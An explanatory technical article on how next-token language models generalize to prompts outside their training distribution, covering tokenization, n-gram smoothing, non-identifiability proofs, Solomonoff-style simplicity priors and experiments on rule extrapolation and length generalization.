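# How next-token predictors generalize to prompts unlike any document in their training data

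## What a next-token predictor learns and what makes a prompt new

A next-token predictor is a model that assigns a probability to each possible next token, or piece of text, given the tokens so far. Large language models such as GPT, Claude and Llama are neural networks that do this. Developers train them on trillions of tokens, and users then give them a text to continue, called a prompt. The model can continue any prompt, even one that resembles nothing in its training data. The training data do not settle how such a prompt should continue, so something else must determine the continuation.

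### Tokens, probabilities and the loss

The pieces are tokens, each of which may be a word, part of a word or a single character. Most models get their vocabulary from byte-pair encoding, which *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes. This procedure splits a body of text into bytes, then repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbours into a new token. Common words end up as one token and rare words as several. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) notes that a prompt never contains an unknown token, because small units stay in the vocabulary and any string can be built from them. A prompt may still contain an anomalous token, which is one the model was hardly trained on.

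The probability of a whole text splits exactly into probabilities of next tokens:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each factor after the first comes from a conditional distribution, which gives the probability of each possible next token after a particular prompt. A model that supplies all of these distributions can assign a probability to any text and can also generate text. In a later draft of the textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), an example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 after the prompt "So long and thanks for". To continue the text, a program draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the prompt and runs the model again on the longer text.

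At each position in the training text, the model receives a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.44 gives a penalty of 1.2 bits, and a probability of 0.01 gives 6.6 bits. The average penalty over the corpus (the body of training text) is the cross-entropy loss, and training adjusts the network's weights to lower it. No model can bring the expected loss below the entropy of the text source, which is the loss that remains even when the model's probabilities match the source's exactly. The excess over that floor is the KL divergence, the average extra loss from predicting with one distribution when the text comes from another. Each prompt counts toward this average in proportion to how often it occurs, so a prompt that never occurs has no effect on it.

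### Base models and post-trained models

A base model has had only this training. Given a question, it continues the document, which may mean answering or adding more questions. A post-trained model is a base model that developers have trained further to act as an assistant or reasoner. They usually start with instruction tuning, which continues the training on instructions paired with suitable responses. Later steps vary. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares six recent base models with their post-trained versions. It lists the stages for OLMo 2 7B as instruction tuning, then training on preferences between answers, then reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. One branch of OLMo 3 skips instruction tuning and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

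Anyone who tests strange prompts needs to report whether the model was post-trained, because post-training adds a second body of data that can completely change the response. The software around a post-trained model also usually puts a system prompt (standing instructions about role and tone) before the user's words.

### Almost every prompt is a new string

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, possible strings of ten tokens. Llama 3's training data had 15.6 trillion tokens and Qwen2.5's had 18 trillion, according to *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026). A corpus of about 10¹³ tokens contains at most about 10¹³ ten-token strings, so training can cover roughly one in 10³⁴ of the possible strings.

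Most of those 10⁴⁷ strings are gibberish, so the calculation overstates the case, but counts from real text are nearly as lopsided. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, searched the Pile, an open corpus of 334 billion tokens, for strings from Reddit posts and scientific papers written after its collection ended. About 5% of the two-token strings and 98% of the ten-token strings were missing from the Pile. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, measured how far back the text before each point in a set of held-out documents matched the training corpus word for word. The median match was six tokens long. A model therefore usually has to continue a text that does not appear in full in its training data, although the last six or so tokens do.

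### How new a prompt can be

A prompt can be new in a much stronger sense than this, and it helps to keep three grades apart:

- A new string of a familiar kind. Nobody has typed this exact request for a recipe with leftover rice and one egg, but the corpus contains thousands of requests like it.
- A prompt of very low probability. The training distribution could produce it in principle, but even an enormous corpus would hold few or no texts of the kind.
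- A prompt of zero probability. It lies outside the support of the training distribution, which is the set of texts to which that distribution gives more than zero probability.

Probability alone does not distinguish a familiar kind of string from a strange one, because every long string is improbable. Suppose ordinary prose has a loss of 3 bits per token. A given twenty-token sentence then has a probability of 2⁻⁶⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁸, and the chance of finding it in a corpus of 10¹³ tokens is around one in 100,000. A string of twenty tokens with a loss of 15 bits each, close to that of tokens picked at random from the whole vocabulary, has a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁰. The corpus will almost certainly contain neither, but the sentence has a lower loss per token and the corpus contains more strings similar to it.

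Prompts with zero probability are easiest to see in an artificial language. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, use a language whose only texts are a run of a's followed by an equally long run of b's. No text in it begins with "abaa", so no true conditional distribution exists after that prompt, but a trained network still produces a next-token distribution. They regard vanishingly small probability as the more realistic case for large models. That seems right for web text, where someone could have typed almost anything. Many writers use "out-of-distribution" for both low-probability and zero-probability prompts, which is harmless only if they say which they mean.

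One common way to give a large model a zero-probability prompt made of plain words is to split the text into tokens differently than in training. During training, the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) always cuts the same text the same way. It makes " cat" a single token, for example, although the vocabulary also allows a space and "cat", or a space, "c" and "at". The number of alternatives grows exponentially with the length of the text. Each alternative gives the model familiar words in a token sequence that never appeared in training.

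Base and post-trained models respond differently to text cut into unusual tokens. When Zheng and colleagues cut prompts into single characters, the base versions of OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 wrote lines such as "I aam glade tio hear". They favour the explanation that the base models treat the odd cuts as misspellings and continue in the same style. When they cut the text at random, the post-trained Qwen2.5 7B kept 93.4% of its benchmark performance and the post-trained OLMo 2 kept 73.1%. Those tests were mostly in English. In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) ran similar tests on post-trained models in 27 languages and found average performance drops from about 10% (Gemma 3 12B) to about 24% (Llama 3.1 8B). Performance fell more in languages whose words the tokenizer already cuts into many pieces.

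### What n-gram models did with a count of zero

Engineers faced the simplest form of the unseen-prompt problem with n-gram models, long before neural networks became the standard way to model language. An n-gram model uses only the last n−1 words of the prompt. It estimates the probability of a next word by dividing the number of times that word followed those n−1 words in the training data by the number of times those n−1 words occurred.

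Jurafsky and Martin's miniature corpus has three sentences: "I am Sam", "Sam I am" and "I do not like green eggs and ham". Take a model that uses the last two words, and a prompt that ends in "like Sam". The corpus contains "like" and it contains "Sam", but it never puts them side by side. The estimate for the three-word string "like Sam I" is therefore

P(I | like Sam) = count(like Sam I) / count(like Sam) = 0/0

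and every other next word fares the same. This is a different failure from an ordinary zero. After "I am", the count for "green" is 0 out of 2, so the model wrongly treats "green" as impossible there. After "like Sam" there is no estimate of any sort.

The old methods all handle an unseen context by adding a rule. Add-one smoothing adds 1 to every count. With ten words and an end-of-sentence mark to choose from, each option gets a probability of (0+1)/(0+11), or about 0.09. Backing off drops the earliest word of the context and tries again. "Sam" occurs twice, once before "I" and once at the end of a sentence, so "I" and the end-of-sentence mark each get 0.5. Interpolation mixes the predictions from contexts of different lengths, here with a weight of 0.7 on what follows "Sam" and 0.3 on how common each token is overall.

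| Next token after "like Sam" | Counts alone | Add-one | Backing off to "Sam" | Interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | 0/0 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| end of sentence | 0/0 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| "am" | 0/0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.04 |
| "green" | 0/0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.02 |

None of these figures comes from observing what follows "like Sam". They depend on assumptions that are not in the corpus. Add-one treats all words as equally likely until the counts show otherwise, and backing off treats near words as more important than distant ones. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) still uses "stupid backoff", a crude variant of backing off that multiplies the score by 0.4 for each word it drops.

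Engineers chose between the rules by setting some text aside and keeping whichever rule, or whichever mixing weights, gave that text the highest probability. Add-one does badly on this test because it moves too much probability to unseen strings. In a small corpus of restaurant queries, for example, it cuts the probability of "to" after "want" from 0.66 to 0.26. But because the set-aside text comes from the same source as the training text, engineers can use it to compare the rules only on new strings of a familiar kind, not on contexts missing from both.

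A neural network never returns 0/0, because it turns any sequence of tokens into probabilities by the same arithmetic. Its weights therefore define a hypothesis, meaning a rule that gives a prediction for every prompt, seen or unseen. Many hypotheses can agree on the training data. For example, two rules could both use the plain counts wherever they exist, but elsewhere one could use add-one smoothing and the other could back off to shorter contexts. Comparing them with the corpus would not tell them apart, a problem statisticians call non-identifiability. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it choose one fitting hypothesis over another. An engineer writes an n-gram model's bias down as a formula, but a network's bias comes from the architecture, the training procedure and the order of the data, and nobody has a formula for it.

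### Whether a language model is only a model of its corpus

Veres (2021), in *Large Language Models are not Models of Natural Language*, proposes replacing the name "language model" with "corpus model". Much of the argument is an analogy with programming languages. Neural networks write code with few syntax errors, but the syntax of code is by design a set of explicit rules, so it would be absurd to offer the network as an alternative theory of that syntax. Veres argues that success with English is therefore no evidence against grammatical rules in English either. Veres adds that performance depends heavily on how developers select and filter the training text, and concludes that the model captures the characteristics of that text and not of the language.

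Grindrod (2024), in *Modelling Language*, replies that a perfect model of the corpus would reproduce it, and that developers work to prevent this. They use training methods that discourage overfitting, judge models on tasks they try to keep out of the training data, and fine-tune models on other data. The point about fine-tuning does not apply to base models, which are not fine-tuned. The point about overfitting is better, and Merrill and colleagues' counts support it. They found that 93% of the ten-token strings the base model Pythia-12B wrote were absent from its training corpus.

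That figure does not refute Veres, since n-gram models also write new sentences and yet stay close to their sources. When Jurafsky and Martin trained n-gram models on Shakespeare and on the *Wall Street Journal*, the two sets of output shared almost no phrases, even short ones. The better objection to the name "corpus model" is that a corpus contains no answer for "like Sam", so a model that gives one must contain something besides the corpus. Veres's observation about selection and filtering still holds, because the choice of text determines how many prompts depend on that additional component.

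### How anyone can know that a prompt was new

For most large models, nobody outside the developer can check whether a prompt, or something close to it, was in the training data. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, scored the documentation of 41 base-model releases against 24 disclosure criteria. Three releases documented which domains their text came from, and two documented which languages. None met the criterion on overlap between training and test data. The 14 releases with open data and code met 16 criteria on average, compared with 5 for the rest, but they also failed the criteria on languages and overlap. Naming a source such as Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, doesn't show which pages the developer kept or how it processed them.

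Even with the whole corpus, it can be hard to tell whether a prompt is new. The Pile comes with a validation set, text that its makers set aside for testing, but Merrill and colleagues found that a quarter of the sampled documents shared a run of 50 tokens with the training set. In 2.4% of cases, the whole thousand-token sample appeared in the training set. Liu and colleagues built a search engine that can catch such copies, counting any string in a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens in under 20 milliseconds on average. But it finds only literal matches, so it misses paraphrases, translations and the same puzzle with other names. A count of zero therefore proves that the exact string is new, but not that the kind of text is.

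Experimenters have found partial ways around this. Some generate the training data from a few rules, as Reizinger and colleagues did with their strings of a's and b's. They then know exactly which prompts have zero probability, but they are limited to small networks and an artificial language. Others rely on dates. A model whose training text stops in a given year has no record of later events, provided the dates are right and no later text was included. However, people mostly report new events in familiar kinds of sentences. Experimenters can also count how rare something is in an open corpus and check whether performance falls as rarity grows. Models with known training data, such as OLMo and Apertus, allow this at a realistic size. These counts can support a claim of low probability but not of zero, and for a post-trained model they must cover the post-training data as well.

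## Mathematical results on why the training loss leaves unseen prompts open

An n-gram model returns 0/0 after "like Sam" because its corpus is small, and a larger corpus would sooner or later supply a count. If a prompt has zero probability under the training distribution, no amount of text from the same source will help. The definition of conditional probability shows why:

P(next | prompt) = P(prompt + next) / P(prompt)

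The conditional probability of a next token is the probability of the prompt followed by that token, divided by the probability of the prompt. If a source never produces the prompt, both probabilities are zero for every next token, so the conditional distribution is undefined.

A neural network does not compute this fraction. It turns the prompt into a vector f(prompt), keeps a vector g(token) for every token in its vocabulary, and calculates

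Q(next | prompt) = exp(f(prompt) · g(next)) / Σ exp(f(prompt) · g(token))

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The scores inside the exponentials are called logits. Every exponential is positive and the denominator adds them all up, so the result is a proper distribution for any prompt whatever.

### Why the loss puts no weight on the answer

The probability of a text is a product of next-token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum. The KL divergence between the source P and the model Q therefore splits into one term per prompt:

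KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(prompt) × KL(P(next | prompt) ‖ Q(next | prompt))

The loss weights each prompt's term by P(prompt), the probability that a text begins with that prompt, so prompts with zero probability don't affect the loss. Reizinger and colleagues point out that any property of a model that depends only on how it completes such prompts is therefore non-identifiable, meaning that even a perfect training loss doesn't determine it. Held-out text has the same weights, so a perfect test loss doesn't determine it either.

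*Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) gives the smallest example, in which every training text has two bits and the first is always 1. One model predicts that a 0 always follows a 0, and another predicts that a 1 always follows a 0. If both models always predict 1 as the first bit and make the same prediction for what follows it, each two-bit text has the same probability under both models.

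### Three predictors that fit the same strings

A slightly larger example shows how sensible the competing hypotheses can be. Suppose a source generates strings of n a's followed by n b's, where n is a positive integer chosen with probability 1/2^n. The first letter is always "a". After a run of a's, the next letter is "a" or "b" with equal probability. After the first "b", more b's follow until the two runs are equally long, and then the string ends. The only uncertainty is the choice of n, which has an entropy of 2 bits, so no predictor can have an expected loss below 2 bits per string.

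Now give a predictor the prompt "bba", which no string from this source begins with. Here are three predictors that all make the correct predictions above:

- Balance adds whichever letter has the lower count once the prompt contains a "b", and stops when the counts are equal.
- Stop adds a "b" if the prompt is a run of a's followed by a shorter run of b's. In every other case where the prompt contains a "b", it ends the string.
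- Restart discards everything before the last run of a's and continues the rest as if it were a new string.

| Prompt | Balance | Stop | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| "aa" | "a" or "b", 1/2 each | "a" or "b", 1/2 each | "a" or "b", 1/2 each |
| "aab" | "b" | "b" | "b" |
| "aabb" | end | end | end |
| "bba" | "a" | end | "a" or "b", 1/2 each |
| Finished text from "bba" | "bbaa" | "bba" | "bbab", "bbaabb", "bbaaabbb" or longer |

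All three reach the minimum expected loss of 2 bits per string, and their losses are equal on any training or test set from this source, so the loss does not favour any of them. Only Balance shows rule extrapolation, because it still makes the numbers of a's and b's match after the prompt has broken the rule that a's come before b's.

A real network cannot match these predictions exactly, because the exponentials in its softmax are never zero. But it can come arbitrarily close, and the loss still gives zero weight to its prediction after "bba".

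### Functional, ε- and parameter non-identifiability

Reizinger and colleagues call the situation in this example functional non-identifiability. The models assign the same probability to every complete text but give different next-token distributions for at least one prompt. This can happen only if some prompts have a probability of exactly zero.

Their notion of ε-non-identifiability covers prompts that are merely very rare. A property of a distribution is ε-non-identifiable if another distribution lies within a KL divergence of ε and lacks the property. Suppose a class of prompts makes up one in 10⁹ of the contexts in the training text, and two models' losses on those prompts differ by 10 nats (a nat is the unit of loss with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). One model then gives the correct next token about 22,000 times the probability that the other does, but their average losses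 differ by only 10⁻⁹ × 10 = 10⁻⁸ nats per token. Trained models almost certainly miss the lowest possible loss by far more than that, so a developer cannot tell from a good loss which of the two models they have.

A corpus of 10¹³ tokens would still include about 10,000 contexts of this class, which may be plenty for a network to learn from. If the class made up one in 10¹⁴ contexts, the same corpus would most likely contain none, and the training loss would in practice leave these prompts as open as those with zero probability. The average loss would be about the same in both cases, so checking whether training covered a kind of prompt requires counting examples.

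Two networks can compute the same function, and so give the same answer to every prompt, with different weights. This is called parameter non-identifiability. For example, a toy network that multiplies its input by two weights computes the same function whether the weights are 2 and 2 or 1 and 4. A small training step on new data changes the product of the weights in proportion to the sum of their squares, which is 8 for the first pair and 17 for the second, so the second network changes about twice as fast. For the same reason, two base models that give identical answers to all prompts, seen or unseen, can give different answers after identical post-training.

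### A near-perfect model that fails to learn in context

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Reizinger and colleagues prove that a model can come arbitrarily close to a source that has this ability and still lack it. They work in the setting of a theory by Xie and colleagues, where the training text comes from a mixture of simple random text generators and a perfect predictor of that text learns in context. For any ε above zero and any sufficiently large number of examples n, some model within a KL divergence of ε of the source gives a wrong top answer after n examples.

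The proof builds such a model by hand:

1. Copy the source's predictions everywhere, except after prompts that consist of n worked examples and a test question.
2. After those prompts, take the two most probable answers and make them almost equal, with the wrong one slightly ahead. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 would become just under 0.45 and just over 0.45.
3. Bound the cost. The right answer loses at most about half its probability, which costs at most about 0.69 nats (the natural logarithm of 2) each time such a prompt occurs.
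4. Bound how often that is. The separator between examples has to turn up at exactly regular intervals, n times over, and the probability of this is at most cⁿ for some c below 1.

The KL divergence is therefore at most about 0.69 × cⁿ. If c were 1/2, this bound would be about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats for thirty examples. Spoiling every prompt with thirty or more examples, rather than only those with exactly thirty, would double the bound.

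With three examples the same bound is 0.09 nats, which is large enough to show up in a loss, so the result has little bearing on short prompts. The proof also shows only that the altered model exists. That model recognises one format and swaps two answers there, and the proof gives no reason to think training would ever produce it. Still, the result means that an excellent loss does not guarantee that a model learns in context.

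### Similar predictions with dissimilar representations

If networks that fit the data equally well had to represent it in the same way, they would probably treat a new prompt alike. A theorem establishes such a match in representation when the predictions are exactly equal. If two models of the exponential form above give identical distributions after every prompt, and their vectors span the whole space, then their vectors are the same up to an invertible linear map (a combination of rotations and stretches). *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) extends the theorem to models whose vectors differ in dimension or do not span the space. In that case only the parts of the vectors that affect the predictions have to match.

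The guarantee fails when the two models' distributions are only nearly identical, as measured by KL divergence. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, construct pairs of models with an arbitrarily small divergence whose prompt vectors are not linear transformations of each other. In the first model, each prompt vector points closest to the vector of one token. To build the second, they shuffle the token vectors and move the prompt vectors along with them. Each prompt keeps the same most likely token, but the other token vectors near it change, so only the ranking of the unlikely tokens differs. Making the token vectors longer lowers the probability of all those unlikely tokens. When they raised the length from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while a similarity score that equals 1 for linearly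 related vectors never rose above 0.001.

Such shuffling also appeared in ordinary training, with image classifiers. Two runs of the same network had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18. One placed its cluster of trucks between cars and ships, the other between cars and horses, and their similarity score was 0.55. The two networks were not close in distribution (their KL divergence was about 1.1), so they illustrate the mechanism but not the theorem. In a separate experiment on synthetic data, wider networks ended up more alike.

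A follow-up by Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, shows that two models with similar logits have similar representations. A small KL divergence guarantees similar logits only if no probability falls below some floor τ, and even then the bound on the squared logit distance is the KL divergence multiplied by 4(log τ)²/τ. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, which makes this factor at least 23 million. The bound is therefore too loose to be useful in practice, since a KL divergence of 0.001 would still allow a squared logit distance of 23,000.

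This removes one reason to expect two such models to agree about a new prompt, but it doesn't prove that they would disagree, since different vectors can lead to the same answer.

### Whether real text gives every string some probability

Web text has no hard rules like those behind the strings of a's and b's, so perhaps every string has some probability of appearing in it. If so, every conditional distribution is defined, and only one set of predictions reaches the lowest possible loss. Reizinger and colleagues accept this, but Marconato and colleagues hold that some strings have zero probability in internet text, while a network gives every string some probability. Looking for examples in a corpus can't settle this, because it can't distinguish a probability of zero from one of 10⁻⁹⁰. But prompts made of ordinary text split into tokens in a way the tokenizer never uses clearly have a probability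 of exactly zero.

Even when the training distribution has full support, the training loss can barely penalize wrong predictions on rare prompts. Suppose the source of a's and b's is noisy, so that one string in 10⁹ comes from a process that picks "a", "b" or the end of the string at random, with a probability of 1/3 each. P(next | "bba") is then defined, and it is 1/3 for each option because only the noise produces strings that begin with "bba". Balance, Stop and Restart all predict something different. If a version of Balance gives "a" a probability of 0.98 after "bba" and the other two options 0.01 each, its expected loss on that prediction is about 2 nats above the minimum. But only one string in 27 billion begins with "bba", so the average loss rises by only about 7 × 10⁻¹¹ nats per string.

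Full support guarantees a unique answer for a learner that has unlimited data and reaches the exact minimum of the loss. A real learner has limited data and doesn't reach the exact minimum. The unique answer also describes whatever rare process produces such strings, which may not be what a user wants from the model.

### Whether the process behind the text defines an answer

The source of the training text may have a definite way of continuing a prompt that it would never produce itself. In an example from Mészáros and colleagues, Charlie takes a sequence generated by Bob's language model and alters it until it has zero probability under the model. He then asks Alice which token the model will produce next. The question has a definite answer, because Bob can run the model on the altered text. Bob's model defines a next-token distribution for every prompt. Many different sets of these distributions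 multiply to give the same joint distribution over texts, so the set contains information that the joint distribution does not.

This is a good reply to anyone who concludes from the 0/0 that there is no right answer, but it doesn't help Alice find the answer. She has seen only texts, and their probabilities are the same whether Bob's model is Balance, Stop or Restart. She needs a preference among the candidates that doesn't come from the data, and Mészáros and colleagues propose a simplicity prior.

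The story fits human writing less well than it fits a network that learns from another model's output. People can continue "bba", and Mészáros and colleagues asked volunteers to do so in a small pilot study. But web text has many authors, and how any of them would continue an impossible beginning depends on how they came across it. An author who thinks it is a typing error will correct it, and one who thinks it is a puzzle will look for a pattern, so the process defines an answer only after someone has specified the author and the circumstances.

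### Whether shared weights settle the answer

The most substantial of the three objections is that the formula for the KL divergence treats each prompt separately, as if a model's answer to "bba" could change without affecting its other answers. In a network, all prompts share the same weights, so training on one changes the answers to others. For example, if a learner can only fit straight lines, two points determine its value everywhere else. If it can also fit curves, it could pass through the same two points and take any value elsewhere.

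Networks do have restrictions of this sort. The prompt vector has far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has tokens (around a thousand or more against 50,000 in GPT-2), so the network cannot produce most conceivable next-token distributions, whether or not it has seen the prompt. Researchers call this the softmax bottleneck. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, found a similar restriction on longer continuations. They arranged a model's logits in a table, with a row for each prompt and columns for possible continuations, and found that they could approximate the table with far fewer numbers. In the base model OLMo 1B, this structure was absent at the start of training and appeared early on.

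As a result, each row is roughly a weighted sum of other rows. Golowich and colleagues used this to continue a target prompt with OLMo 1B while querying the model only on unrelated, nonsensical prompts. The continuations were coherent, and they matched the model's own predictions more closely than intermediate checkpoints from its training did. A trained model's behaviour on nonsense is evidently closely linked to its behaviour on ordinary text.

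But these links are properties of a trained model, and the weights in the sum are measured on that model. Another network with the same loss could have different links. The restrictions also allow very different answers. Reizinger and colleagues trained transformers with the same architecture to nearly the same loss on aⁿbⁿ strings. After prompts that broke the aⁿbⁿ rule, the networks balanced the number of a's and b's in 43.7% of cases with ordinary training, 0% with extra training against balancing, and 83% with extra training towards it.

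## Theories of which fitting hypothesis a network adopts

Balance, Stop and Restart all reach the minimum loss, so the network's inductive bias must determine which one it adopts. The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the same problem in the 1950s for any reasoning from past cases to new ones.

### Goodman's problem for text

Goodman invented the word "grue" for anything that is either examined before a certain date and green, or not examined before then and blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but they imply different colours for emeralds not examined before that date.

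The same thing can happen with text. Suppose a model's training text ends in 2025 and the prompt is the top of a news page dated 2031. One hypothesis is that documents dated after 2025 read like recent ones, and another is that they read like science fiction. Both may fit the corpus, which contains no news from 2031. The corpus probably contains some novels set in 2031, so the science fiction hypothesis is less contrived than grue. But the novels don't rule out the first hypothesis, because a network could recognise them as fiction by their style and ignore the date.

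Goodman argued that whether "grue" is more complicated than "green" depends on the words one starts with. The definition of "grue" mentions a date, but someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue if examined before the date, green otherwise) would need a date to define "green".

### Solomonoff's prior

In 1964 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed measuring simplicity by the length of computer programs. If a computer runs a program whose bits are chosen by coin flips, a particular program of k bits comes up with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so the computer is more likely to print texts that have short programs. If M(x) is the probability that its output begins with x, the probability Solomonoff assigns to y coming after x is M(xy)/M(x), as *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) explains.

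The same prediction can be written as a weighted average over all hypotheses a computer can run. A simplicity prior gives each hypothesis a starting weight of about 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of its shortest program. After every symbol, the method multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability the hypothesis assigned to that symbol.

The starting weights matter little. Sterkenburg (2026) proves in *Solomonoff induction* that the average's total loss on a sequence exceeds any one hypothesis's loss by at most −log₂ of that hypothesis's starting weight. If the true hypothesis takes 1,000 bits to describe, the average's total loss is at most 1,000 bits higher than the true hypothesis's, however long the sequence gets, which is at most 0.001 bits per symbol over a million symbols.

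No computer can carry out this method exactly. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the basic argument in 1963. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a sequence of 0s and 1s by choosing, at each step, a symbol to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 1/2. A computer can generate this sequence, so a universal predictor should eventually learn it, but this predictor never will.

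### A version for prompts that never occur

Solomonoff's method predicts a single sequence, and the prompt is simply the part of it that has appeared so far. A hypothesis that makes wrong predictions on this sequence keeps losing weight. A language model's prompt is separate from its training texts, so Mészáros and colleagues compute the weights from a training set D. They also treat a hypothesis h as a complete list of next-token distributions, including those after prompts with zero probability. The prediction is

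P(next | prompt, D) = Σ w(h | D) × h(next | prompt)

where the weight w(h | D) is proportional to 2^(−K(h)) × h(D). Here K(h) is the length of the shortest program that computes h's predictions for every prompt, and h(D) is the probability that h gives to the training set.

The prompt itself does not change the weights. If it did, the prompt "bba" would multiply the weights of Balance, Stop and Restart by zero, and the calculation would end in 0/0 again.

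Suppose that, in some programming language, Balance takes 40 bits and Stop takes 43 (invented numbers, and much too small for real programs). Both give every training set from the aⁿbⁿ source the same probability, so h(D) cancels:

w(Balance) / w(Stop) = 2⁻⁴⁰ / 2⁻⁴³ = 8

With only these two hypotheses, Balance has a weight of 8/9 and Stop has 1/9. After "bba", Balance predicts "a" and Stop predicts the end of the string, so the weighted average probability of "a" is 8/9.

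It helps to add a hypothesis that the data can test. Coin predicts the same as the others until the first "b", and then adds another "b" or ends the string with equal probability. It doesn't need to count, so let its program take only 30 bits. Its loss on a string with n a's is n bits higher than that of Balance or Stop, which comes to 2 bits per string on average. In a typical training set, the weights develop like this:

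| Training strings | Coin (30 bits) | Balance (40 bits) | Stop (43 bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 5 | 47.1% | 47.1% | 5.9% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 88.8% | 11.1% |
| 100 | practically 0 | 88.9% | 11.1% |

Coin starts with far more weight than Balance or Stop, but ten strings are enough to overcome that advantage. Balance still has eight times the weight of Stop in every row. Ordinary Solomonoff prediction converges on the truth whatever the starting weights, because the sequence keeps providing evidence about every hypothesis. Here the training data provides no evidence about how to continue "bba", so the answers to that prompt depend on the prior even with unlimited data.

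Mészáros and colleagues found that a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) went through similar stages when learning aⁿbⁿ strings. It first gave high probability to all strings with the a's before the b's, as Coin does, and later only to those with equal numbers of each. They attribute this order to a simplicity bias. However, the rule that "a" never follows "b" involves only pairs of neighbouring tokens, so a network might learn it first even without a general bias towards short programs.

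### Measurements of simplicity in language models

The formula describes how an ideal learner should answer, and real networks may behave quite differently. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, looked for a simplicity bias in GPT-3, a family of base models. They generated number sequences from small formulas that combine the number 2 and the position i by addition, multiplication and integer division. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15. They defined a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest formula that produces it. The average probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with its complexity, roughly as under Solomonoff's prior. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, assigned simple sequences a higher probability than much smaller versions did.

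GPT-3 may have learned this preference for simple sequences from its corpus, which surely contains many simple number sequences. So Goldblum and colleagues also tested GPT-2 networks with random weights, which had seen no text. They had each network write ten symbols using two tokens, and measured a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest block that can be repeated to produce it. Sequences such as 0000000000 and 0101010101 came up far more often than by chance. Pretrained GPT-2 favoured simple sequences even more strongly. At least some of the bias therefore comes from the architecture and how developers set the initial weights.

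But these experiments measure the simplicity of outputs, while the formula for unseen prompts concerns the simplicity of whole hypotheses. A model that tends to produce repetitive text may still be following a complicated rule. For example, after "bba", Stop leaves the text as it is and Balance adds another "a", so Stop has the shorter output even if its program is longer.

Sterkenburg describes an experiment by Mingard and colleagues (2025) that bears more directly on which hypotheses a network adopts. They drew random weights for a network with a few binary inputs and recorded the function it computed across all combinations of input values. The probability of getting a given function was close to 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the function's complexity as estimated by a standard compression algorithm. However, these networks were fully connected and much simpler than language models.

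### Programs that are short for a transformer

In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) propose that a transformer tends to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits its training data. They designed RASP-L, a programming language, to match what transformers do. Each line of a RASP-L program corresponds to at most one transformer layer. The language has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, and it allows only simple operations on token positions. If the shortest program that fits the training data also works on longer inputs, the transformer should too.

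Small transformers were trained from scratch on one task at a time and tested on inputs longer than any in training. The training distribution had a maximum length, so these inputs had zero probability under it.

| Task | Short RASP-L program found | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Count from one number to another | yes | nearly perfect at length 150 after training up to length 60 |
| Copy a string with no repeated token | yes | perfect at length 50 after training up to length 40 |
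| Copy a string made of two tokens | no | failed |
| Add two decimal numbers | no | no better than chance |
| Say whether the number of 1s is even (parity) | no | no better than chance |

"No program found" means only that the researchers could not write one, and they knew from earlier work that addition and parity were hard. Their changes to the task format are better evidence. They put a letter before each digit to mark its position and had the model write the answer starting from the last digit, which makes the RASP-L program for addition much shorter. Most networks trained on numbers of more than 40 digits then added 50-digit numbers perfectly. Letting the model write intermediate steps did the same for parity. Intermediate steps made performance worse on finding the most common token in a string, a task for which they make the program longer. The training data also had to be varied.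 Networks trained to count on sequences of a single length did not generalize at all, presumably because a shorter program fits that data.

Zhou and colleagues say RASP-L predicts behaviour, but they do not claim that the networks contain RASP-L programs. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that a task may be hard to learn even if a short program solves it. A large transformer with random weights mixes many computations chaotically, so training may not find the short program.

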